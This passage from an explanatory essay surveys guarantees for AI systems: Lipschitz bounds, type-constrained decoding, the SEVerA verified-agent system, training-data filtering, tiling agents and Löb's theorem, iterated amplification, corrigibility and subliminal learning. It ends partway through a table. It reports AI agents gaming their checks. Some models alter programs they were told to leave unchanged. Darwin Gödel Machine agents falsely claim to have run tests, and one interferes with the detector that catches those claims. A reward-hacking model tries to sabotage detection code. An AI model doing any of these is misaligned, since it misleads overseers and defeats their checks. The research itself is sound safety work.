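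*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the method, explains that these bounds multiply. Suppose three layers have bounds 2, 3 and 0.5, and the input moves by 0.1. The first layer's output moves by at most 0.2, the second's by at most 0.6 and the third's by at most 0.3. The whole network therefore has a bound of 2 × 3 × 0.5, or 3. If every layer has bound 1, so does the network, however many layers it has.

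A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights has a bound equal to the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. Ordinary training puts no limit on that factor. One remedy is to divide the matrix by the factor every time the layer runs, which keeps the bound at 1 for any weights training produces, except all zeros. The usual operation between such layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero, already has bound 1.

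Suppose a classifier with a Lipschitz bound of 1 labels an image "yes" when its output is positive, and its output for a certain image is 0.8. No change to the image smaller than 0.8 can make the output negative, so the label stays "yes". With a bound of 2, the safe distance would be 0.4. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) states the general rule that the safe distance is inversely proportional to the bound.

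The Lipschitz bound holds for all weights, but the output of 0.8 comes from running the trained network. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the two together certify a decision. The certificate covers only the decision's stability, not its correctness, so a network that outputs 0.8 for every image can be certified even though it always answers "yes".

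Multiplying the bounds can also overstate how sensitive a network is. Suppose one layer doubles its first number and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has bound 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the tightest bound is 1. Requiring every layer to have bound 1 would exclude this harmless pair. According to *ECLipsE* (2024), the product is rather conservative, and calculating the tightest bound is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

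### Checking each piece of a program as the model writes it

A language model draws each token of a program from a list of probabilities. In constrained decoding, a checker examines each token the model draws. If the token would make it impossible to finish with a valid program, the checker sets its probability to zero and the model draws again.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes models write well-typed programs. Its checker tests whether the text so far can be continued into a well-typed program. An ordinary type checker wouldn't work because it is designed for finished programs and would reject nearly everything half-written. The property of having a well-typed continuation is an inductive invariant, because the empty program has it and the checker admits only tokens that preserve it. The checker lets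 the model stop only when the program is complete and well typed, so every program the system finishes is well typed, even if the model's weights are random.

The checker searches for a suitable continuation to find out whether one exists. Suppose the text so far ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires text. Closing the bracket now would be a type error. The checker looks through the operations available on numbers, finds that `.toString()` turns a number into text, and lets the model continue that way. The search skips very complicated types, so the checker rejects some valid programs, but it never approves text that can't be completed into a well-typed program.

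Mündler and colleagues proved this for a small language and extended the method to a large part of TypeScript. They tested six models on short programming tasks. Because their checker didn't support every feature of TypeScript, they used it only to redo programs that had failed to compile. When models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, compilation errors fell by 75% on one set of tasks and 52% on another. Enforcing grammar alone would have prevented far fewer errors, since only about 6% were syntax errors.

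The remaining errors came mostly from programs that the models never finished, which the guarantee doesn't cover. For example, the checker stopped CodeLlama from sorting a number. The model converted the number to text instead, then kept adding conversions and never completed the program.

The method improved correctness much less than it reduced compilation errors. The number of new programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5%. The median time per program rose by 39% on one set of tasks and 52% on the other. In one case a function could end without returning a number, so the checker required another statement and the model added `return 1`. This happened to be correct, but the checker would also have accepted `return 7`.

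### SEVerA

Checking tokens one at a time can also distort what a model writes. Suppose a model starts 90% of its programs with A and 10% with B, and that all the programs starting with B are valid but only 1% of those starting with A are. Then about 8% of its valid programs start with A. A token-by-token checker would still let 90% of programs start with A, because some valid programs do, and would then force the model into continuations it would rarely have chosen.

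This is one reason why Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, check whole outputs instead. Their system, also called SEVerA, writes agents, which here are programs that call language models or other networks to do a task. The user supplies a specification that the agent must meet on every valid input and a reward that measures how well it does the task. SEVerA then works in four stages:

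1. A language model called the planner attaches a contract to each model call, stating what the output must satisfy. It also writes a fallback, a program that meets the contract without using a trained model.
2. The planner writes the agent in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
3. The verifier checks that every fallback meets its contract, and that the agent meets the specification as long as the contracts hold. If a check fails, the planner tries again.
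4. Training adjusts the weights of the models inside the agent to earn more reward.

When the agent calls a model, it takes up to five samples and returns the first that passes the contract check. After each failure, it sends the model the conditions that the sample violated. If all five samples fail, the agent uses the fallback. As with Melo and colleagues' judge-and-dummy filter, the guarantee holds whatever the weights are, so the fourth stage can't invalidate it. SEVerA adds a proof that the contracts on separate calls together ensure that the whole program meets its specification.

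One of the tasks was to recover a formula from noisy data, given that its value is at least $x^{0.8}$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 and at least $\sqrt{x}$ for larger $x$. The planner wrote an agent that outputs $ax^d$ for positive $x$. Small networks supply $a$ and $d$, and contracts keep $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8. For $x$ below 1, raising the exponent makes the result smaller, so $x^d$ is at least $x^{0.8}$. For $x$ above 1, raising it makes the result larger, so $x^d$ is at least $x^{0.5}$. Multiplying by $a$ can't make the result smaller, because $a$ is at least 1. The formula therefore respects both limits whatever the networks' weights, and training only had to fit the data. Training produced $1.11x^{0.503}$, and the true formula was $\sqrt{1.23x}$, or about $1.109x^{0.5}$.

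In another task, the agent adds hints to a Dafny program so that the verifier can prove it correct. The contract forbids any other change to the program, and the fallback returns it unchanged. Models sometimes cheat by altering the program when nothing prevents it. On one benchmark, 76.8% of the outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 used alone passed the verifier, but only 73.7% both passed and left the original program intact.

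The table compares SEVerA with the best rival system on each benchmark. SEVerA had no violations on any of them.

| Task | Rival's score (%) | Rival's violations (%) | SEVerA's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof hints, HumanEvalDafny | 86.9 | 4.0 | 97.0 |
| Proof hints, DafnyBench | 81.6 | 8.2 | 89.1 |
| Customer service, retail | 42.2 | 0 | 53.6 |
| Customer service, airline | 39.4 | 0 | 52.6 |
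| Algebra from word problems | 44.7 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In customer service, the specification requires every action to follow company policy, such as the rules on refunds. When Banerjee and colleagues removed SEVerA's constraints on the airline task, the score fell to 44.7% and the violation rate rose to 25.5%. For the formulas, SEVerA found a verified program in 33 of 35 cases.

The scores are less certain than the absence of violations, which the proof guarantees even for untested inputs. Algebra was the only task that involved fine-tuning a language model, and its test set had about 50 questions. Fine-tuning raised the score from 53.2% to 66.0%, a difference of about six questions, and a few lucky answers could account for much of that.

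A safe output may still be useless. On the airline task, the fallback produced the final output 21.6% of the time, and an agent that used only the fallback scored 5.4%.

### What SEVerA takes on trust

SEVerA's proof depends on the specification and on the checkers the user supplies, such as the one that compares the original program with the annotated one. If that checker overlooks some kind of edit, the proof still succeeds and the agent can cheat. The proof also depends on Dafny's verifier and on the software that translates the finished agent from Dafny into Python.

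The user also supplies axioms about library functions, which the verifier accepts without proof. One axiom in the paper, as printed, states that for every real number $x$ up to 1, a higher power of $x$ is never greater than a lower one. This is false for negative numbers, since $(-1)^2$ is 1 and $(-1)^1$ is −1. The error is harmless in the example above, where the agent takes powers only of positive numbers, but the verifier could not have detected it, because the axioms are its only information about the power function.

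### What never entered the training data

A clamp or a checker works only while it stays in place, and anyone who downloads a network's weights can run them without it. Leaving information out of the training data limits the weights themselves.

Let $S$ be a secret, $D$ everything that enters training and $W$ the resulting weights. Training computes $W$ from $D$, perhaps with random numbers that are unrelated to $S$. The data-processing inequality then states that

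$$I(S; W) \le I(S; D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. If $S$ is independent of $D$, the right-hand side is zero, so the weights reveal nothing about $S$. Suppose a bank picks a random six-digit code and nothing that depends on it enters training. A model then has a one in a million chance of guessing the code from its weights, regardless of its size or how its developers trained it. Differential privacy limits what the weights reveal about records that training did use, whereas this result covers secrets that never got in.

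But $D$ has to cover everything, including any earlier model that training started from, people's feedback and the engineers' choices. If a document reveals the first two digits of the code, the model's chance of guessing it rises to one in 10,000. If engineers train many models and keep one because it guessed the code, their choice has leaked the secret.

Unlike a random code, dangerous knowledge is seldom independent of other knowledge. A model that had learned arithmetic would still work out that 17 × 23 is 391 even if every statement of that fact were deleted from its training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applies the same point to filtering. If harmful documents are independent of the safe ones, complete filtering ensures that the weights contain no information about the harmful documents, but the safe documents may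 still teach a model enough to do the harmful task.

### Filtering hazardous biology

Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much filtering achieves in practice. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training.

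The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a version that didn't show the choices together, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

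The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous topics. Models with the best safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a network's internal activity on hazardous topics. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid it, but didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

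Filtering did not stop the models from making good use of a scientific abstract in the prompt that contained the answer. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract. We should expect this weakness, because the data-processing inequality limits only what is in the weights. An agent that can search the web can find the missing text online.

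O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that someone who can run a hundred could easily run more. They think good data may be the attacker's main difficulty, since the test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

### How long the ignorance lasts

In later experiments, filtering slowed recovery but didn't prevent it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a strictly filtered model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 50 for a model that had "unlearned" the material after training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering made a model worse at predicting laboratory measurements on viral proteins, but training it on the withheld data removed any measurable gap.

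*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) removed the programming language Rust from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights, though the filter missed about 259,000 tokens. When asked for Rust, the filtered model still produced code that compiled 17.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model. After both models trained on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the filtered model's rate was 37.4% and the unfiltered model's was 41.1%. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company could use this by releasing a filtered model to the public and training the withheld material back in for trusted users.

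Slow recovery during fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports that engineers can rewrite a model's weights so that it behaves the same but takes longer to fine-tune. In some runs, this made an unfiltered model slower to recover than a filtered one from the *Deep Ignorance* project.

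Filtering is also more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds that filtering gives little lasting protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to try to help with a crime.

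### Is this only a guarantee of form?

One objection is that these methods guarantee properties like ranges and types, which are a small part of what people want from an AI system. This limit is partly logical, because any property that holds for all weights also holds for random weights, so it can't be one that a network has to learn.

SEVerA's contracts can be more substantial because a checker can reject bad outputs, but each fallback must meet its contract without a trained model. The planner can require that the agent leave a program intact, because a fallback can return it unchanged. It can't require that the hints always enable a proof, because no available fallback could ensure this. That goal belongs in the reward and isn't guaranteed. The guarantee therefore covers only what an ordinary program could already do, and people use a trained model for the rest.

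Even so, such a guarantee can shorten a safety argument considerably. With the clamp on the insulin pump, developers don't have to show that the network never outputs a dose of 250 units. If every patient can tolerate any dose between 0 and 10 units, the clamp is enough. If 10 units could kill a patient who needs none, most of the safety argument remains, because developers must still show that the network outputs suitable doses within that range. Developers should therefore look at the worst output that a constraint permits. For example, the airline agent failed to resolve 47% of requests even though it never broke a policy.

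Constraints don't always make a system worse at its task. SEVerA scored higher with them than without them, and Banerjee and colleagues argue that blocking shortcuts pushed the planner towards better programs. However, SEVerA took 1.9 to 2.5 times as long as the bare model on the proof-hint tasks. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, some agent that satisfies the constraints earns at least as much reward as the unconstrained model. One condition is that an output that obeys the specification always earns more than one that breaks it. This is reasonable for proof hints, where altering the program is cheating, but less so for an airline whose refund policy didn't anticipate a passenger's situation, because the constraints may forbid the most helpful action.

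## Systems that build their own successors

When a process produces the next version of itself, each generation has to pass a property on to the one after it. AI companies now have a practical interest in how well this works: Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. (Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.)

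In principle, if the first system has a property and every system with that property builds only successors that share it, then by induction every system in the line has it. The second condition may be hard to verify, because the builder may be a network that nobody fully understands and the successor may be more capable than the builder.

### A machine that proves each rewrite

One approach is to have the builder prove that each change is good. Schmidhuber first described such a system in *Gödel Machines* in 2003. A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and a utility function, which measures how well it is doing. Part of the code searches for a proof that a rewrite of the code is useful. As soon as the machine finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

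Suppose the machine finds a faster way to sort lists. It has to prove that switching now would be better than continuing to search, since the search might find something even better. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal. This is true only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the utility function ignores some harm, a rewrite that causes the harm can pass. The machine also never makes an improvement it can't prove to be one.

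### Löb's theorem

A machine that replaces its proof searcher has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet. It would help if the machine could first prove that everything its proof system proves is true, but a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out.

Löb's theorem applies to any proof system that includes basic arithmetic. If such a system proves "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it also proves P. For example, a system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove even this small part of its own soundness.

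The proof uses a self-referential sentence L equivalent to □L → P, or "if the system can prove this sentence, then P". The proof also assumes that the system proves □P → P.

1. If the system can prove L, it can also prove □L, because checking a proof is mechanical. L and □L together give P, so it can prove P.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. Combining this with □P → P, it proves □L → P.
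4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L, and it can therefore prove □L.
5. From L and □L, it proves P.

*AI reflection problem* explains that adding the general rule "whatever is provable is true" to a formal system lets it derive any statement, including contradictions, if "provable" means provable in the enlarged system. It is safe to add to ordinary arithmetic the axiom that everything provable in ordinary arithmetic alone is true. The resulting system is stronger and can show that the old system's proofs are reliable, but not that its own are.

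### Why each successor needs a weaker proof system

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to agents that build similar agents, repeating like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a proof system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T.

The agent can prove that its successor will act only when T proves the action safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it must also prove that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. If T could prove this for some action, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that action safe, however disastrous it was. So the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if T is sound and the successor would be safe.

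An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the axiom that everything $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$. After 100 generations the successor has only $T_0$ and can't approve another agent of the same kind, and starting from $T_{1000}$ only postpones this.

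People want a more capable successor because it will think of things its builder couldn't, so the agent can't avoid the problem by checking each of its successor's actions in advance. The central difficulty in Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* is that an agent needs to reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than it is, so it has to rely on general facts about how they reason.

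### Partial remedies

Most of this research came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. One of its remedies, polymorphism, adds an unspecified level to the proof system. An agent at any level can vouch for an agent one level down, and because the level is unspecified, both agents can have identical written rules.

Another remedy, proposed by Paul Christiano, replaces proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows that a system can consistently hold nearly exact beliefs about its own probabilities. For example, if it gives a statement a probability strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, it can be certain that the probability lies in that range. It can't always be certain of the exact value, and this imprecision avoids the contradiction. The proof shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists but gives no practical way to compute it.

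*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it as it computes for longer. The probabilities act as prices, and no efficient trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by betting against them. It follows that the inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities. Roughly, it gives a statement a probability of at least about 90%, conditional on later giving it a probability above 90%. But this result holds only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long it takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The result also concerns beliefs about mathematics and doesn't ensure that a successor will have the same goals.

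In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves and so has no motive to change them. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance, covering every situation it might meet. If only outward behaviour affects the payoff, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it.

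An agent that makes one choice at a time may have a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it will press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red, although it would earn more if it rewrote itself to always press green. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent doesn't prefer to modify itself if these coordination problems never arise. They find this unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself follows only from their assumption that it regards its own decisions as good.

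Even a perfect tiling theorem would show only that a property persists from a system to its successors, not that the property is desirable. An agent that wants to cover the planet with solar panels has good reason to keep that goal and pass it on.

It isn't clear how much Löb's obstacle matters for AI systems that don't choose actions by proving theorems. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, published comments from a reviewer who understood MIRI to believe that whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct practical reasoning that has to be robust. The reply was that this didn't quite capture MIRI's view.

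A simpler solution is to keep the proof checker fixed. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that programs able to modify themselves should attach a proof to each modification, so that people can still prove facts about the whole system. If the checker never changes and people trust it on independent grounds, no part of the system has to prove its own soundness. SEVerA also relies on a fixed checker while training changes an agent's weights. The drawback is that the system can never improve the checker, and somebody has to write a specification worth proving.

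### Keeping what tests well

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, does not require proofs. It keeps an archive of coding agents that all use the same language model. It picks an agent, usually one with a good score, and has it edit its own code, such as its tools and the way it plans its work. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real faults from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

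The same paper reports that some agents falsely claimed to have run tests on their code. When the researchers scored agents on how well they avoided such claims, one got a high score by interfering with how the claims were detected, without fixing the fault. This kind of cheating is serious in a line of successors because later agents start from the altered code.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that working systems have generally replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical estimates or benchmark scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, depends on tests designed by people. Requiring every generation to pass the same test guarantees only that each one achieves a passing score on those tasks.

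### Iterated amplification

Christiano's iterated amplification is an attempt to make the induction work for trained networks. It starts with an AI assistant that is aligned, which here means that it tries to do what its user wants. A round has two steps:

- Amplification: a person answers harder questions with the help of many copies of the assistant.
- Distillation: developers train a new network to give the team's answers quickly and without the team. This network is the assistant in the next round.

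To decide whether a city should build a tram line, the person might ask one copy to estimate passenger numbers, another to estimate the cost of the track and a third to check both answers. If each team has ten copies, then after six rounds the network imitates an organisation of a million first-round assistants.

Every assistant in the series is aligned if the first one is and two lemmas hold: a person working with aligned assistants forms an aligned team, and a network trained to imitate an aligned team is aligned.

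Critics of the amplification lemma point out that good parts can make a bad whole, as when two editing programs that each change only one word change two when used together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others add that a large team of copies can carry out a procedure that none of them understands. Each copy might do its small calculation correctly, yet the combined result might be a plan that no copy would have approved. In response, Christiano proposes that the person break questions down only in ways they understand, and that some copies check the overall approach. This may make the team less capable, because some tasks may not divide into pieces that a person can judge. An experienced doctor, for instance, may recognise an illness without being able to explain how.

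The problems with gradient descent also apply to the distillation lemma. The new network learns to match the team on the training questions, but networks that match on one set of questions can behave very differently on others, as the 100 BERTs did after matching on the standard test. Christiano replies that the team is more capable than the network it is training, so it can search for questions on which the network would behave badly and look inside the network for signs of trouble. That advantage helps only if people have tools good enough to detect a bad motive inside the network before the network acts on it.

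### How errors add up

Both lemmas are more likely to hold approximately than exactly, and small errors can compound over many generations. If each generation retains 99% of some good quality, about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) remains after 100 generations.

Now suppose each generation removes a tenth of the error it inherits and adds 0.01 of its own. If $e_n$ is the error in generation $n$,

$$e_{n+1} = 0.9\,e_n + 0.01.$$

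If one generation's error is below 0.1, the next generation's error is below 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1, so "the error is below 0.1" is an inductive invariant. In a line that starts with no error, the error reaches 0.065 after ten generations and approaches 0.1 without reaching it. In a line that starts with an error of 0.5, the error falls towards 0.1.

| Share of inherited error passed on | New error per generation | Error after 100 generations, starting from 0 |
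|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | just under 0.1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 110% | 0.01 | over 1,000 |

If each generation passes on a share $c$ of its error, with $c$ below 1, and the next generation adds new error $b$, the long-run error is $b/(1-c)$. Halving $b$ halves the long-run error, which also depends heavily on the share each generation corrects, $1-c$. With $b$ at 0.01, the long-run error is 0.1 when $c$ is 0.9 and 1 when $c$ is 0.99.

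The same sum appears in research on model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output gradually lose the rarer kinds of output. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, cites a theorem for training in which a constant fraction $\alpha$ of the data is real. After $t$ generations, the limit on the accumulated drift is proportional to

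$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^t}{\alpha}.$$

This grows by 1 in each generation with no real data, but never exceeds 10 if 10% of the data are real. Real data help because they don't depend on earlier models' errors.

According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, John von Neumann suspected in the 1940s that machines below a certain complexity would build simpler machines, and that machines above it could build others as complex as themselves or more so.

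### Does corrigibility correct itself?

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, and preferably helps them do so. Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that this property tends to repair itself. A roughly corrigible system can be expected to help its overseers find its faults and build a successor with fewer. In the arithmetic above, $c$ would be below 1. Most goals lack this advantage, because a system with a slightly wrong goal has no reason to build a successor with the right one.

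Yudkowsky expects the opposite. An agent is less likely to achieve almost any goal if somebody switches it off or changes the goal, so he thinks that deference conflicts with competent planning and will tend to erode as the agent's planning improves. If he is right, $c$ could exceed 1. Demski and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of trust, since a corrigible AI has to be content to leave decisions about itself to people, even when it could influence them.

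Christiano's argument is more convincing for faults that don't affect the system's honesty than for faults that do. Suppose each generation adds 0.01 of new error, including 0.001 that affects how the system finds and reports faults and that nobody ever notices. The rest of the error stays below 0.09, but the unnoticed part reaches 0.1 after 100 generations and keeps growing. The reward-hacking model that Anthropic trained sometimes tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking, which shows that such faults can arise.

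Nobody has yet measured $c$ for corrigibility over a long line of AI systems, and each side reasons largely from how it expects capable agents to think.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A successor can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In another experiment, earlier fine-tuning on insecure code had made the teacher misaligned. Its student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open questions, even though the researchers had also filtered out numbers with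 sinister associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent towards some goal, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs. To a first approximation, the student's step never takes it further from the teacher's goal.

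If the teacher's weights have moved a small amount $\Delta$ from the student's, its output on an input differs from the student's by about $\nabla f \cdot \Delta$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Gradient descent moves the student by a positive multiple of $(\nabla f \cdot \Delta)\nabla f$. The component of this movement along $\Delta$ is proportional to $(\nabla f \cdot \Delta)^2$, which can't be negative.

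For example, suppose the network outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both models start with weights (0, 0). The teacher is trained to output 2 for the input (1, 1), which takes its weights to (1, 1). The student is trained only on the input (1, 0), for which the teacher outputs 1, so the student's weights become (1, 0). The student's output for (1, 1) has risen from 0 to 1, halfway to the teacher's, although it was never trained on that input. A student that starts at (4, −2) already outputs 2 for (1, 1), but the same training takes its weights to (1, −2), and its output falls to −1. Imitation can therefore move a student away from the teacher's trait when the two start with different weights.

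The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which may be tiny or zero. It also does not show that shared starting weights are necessary, although in experiments Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

### Conflicting results in 2026

*Subliminal Learning* fine-tuned open models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits its complexity. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate values. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. When they trained all the model's weights instead, the transfer disappeared.

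Nief and colleagues also found that the transfer depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, which began "You are Qwen". With no instructions the figure was 13%, compared with 9% before training. Switching on the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. They conclude that this is a fragile way to pass on behaviour.

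Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) got transfer in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, when they trained all its weights with plain gradient descent. They also used LoRA to test pairs of models with different histories. For each student, they trained a control on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to choose the animal, and the median gain among those students.

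| What the Pythia models shared | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Preferences passed even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, in 14% of cases. So neither LoRA nor shared starting weights are necessary for subliminal learning, but the effect is far weaker when the models differ. The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Nief and colleagues may be right about the larger models they tested, although their title makes a broader claim.

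Tang and colleagues also tested a form of distillation that companies increasingly use, in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next token. Preferences passed on with less training than in the number experiments, and a few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

A student model may acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models preferences for particular colours, animals and cities, then measured how much more likely each possible answer became in the students. In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher with a preference for emerald could increase its student's preference for green. The teacher and student always started from the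 same model.

For iterated amplification, this means a new network may pick up traits from the team beyond the answers it learns to imitate, and removing suspicious answers may not prevent this. Good traits might also pass on this way, but developers would have to measure them in the new network to know.

### Trusting trust

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a deliberate version of hidden inheritance in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Someone alters a compiler so that it adds a hidden weakness to certain programs and repeats the alteration whenever it compiles a new version of itself. They then restore the compiler's original source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but the alteration is an inductive invariant because each compiler in the line adds it to the next.

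David A. Wheeler later developed a check for such alterations. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been altered, the output should match it bit for bit. The alteration would survive only if the unrelated compiler contained a matching one.

Developers have no equivalent check for networks. Two unrelated training runs on the same data give different weights even if nothing is wrong, so a difference between them isn't evidence of tampering. Repeating a run exactly, with the same teacher and seed, shows that the developer described the run accurately, but also reproduces any trait the teacher passed on.

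### Checks on agents that modify themselves

Some safeguards test each proposed change before an agent adopts it. An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable if the agent checks the results after every task and stops when they look good, because even a useless change will eventually look good by chance. An anytime-valid test keeps its limit on errors no matter how often the agent checks or when it stops.

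A long series of such tests also needs a total error budget, for the same reason that a series of releases does. One schedule that Sengupta uses gives the $k$th test a share

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\log^2(k+1)},$$

where $\delta_0$ is the whole budget and $Z$ makes the shares add up to it. The twentieth test gets about one six-hundredth of the budget. If the shares halved each time, it would get about a millionth, and it would need much more evidence to approve anything.

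*SGM* (2025) describes a Statistical Gödel Machine that uses a budget of this kind. If each test is valid given everything that has happened so far, the budget limits the chance that the machine ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement on the specified objective. Concluding that the machine will probably never get worse requires further conditions, including that the objective stays the same.

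Sengupta's agent leaves its language model alone and changes only the instructions, tools and procedures around it. Each proposed edit is tested by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. The test takes a cautious estimate of the gain and subtracts an allowance for how the edit changes the conditions under which the agent is judged. If the result is too low, the agent keeps the old version. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee holds in practice, because the underlying theorems assume that the system being evaluated doesn't affect the data or the evaluator. A self-modifying agent violates this assumption, so the guarantee is unproved for it, though it may still hold.

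In trials on 52 programming tasks, Sengupta's methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could account for some of the gain. The live trials left out the test for self-edits because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about how well the test works.

A statistical test can also measure the wrong thing. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simple simulated world, where an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four versions of the agent's program each earned 50 points in five steps, but two of them knocked the sushi off the belt. An evaluator that receives only the points and steps can't distinguish the four versions, however carefully it is calibrated.

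DoppelVet looks for an alternative to the proposed change that scores the same but behaves visibly differently. It runs both from the same starting state and asks a language model whether the proposed change is riskier than the alternative. It asks twice, swapping the order of the two options, because order can influence the model's judgement. If it finds no suitable alternative, or the two answers conflict, the agent stays unchanged.

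Duan and colleagues followed 464 programs through ten rounds of self-modification, with later monitoring and the ability to undo changes switched off.

| Method of approving changes | Accepted a harmful change | Degraded at some point | Degraded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
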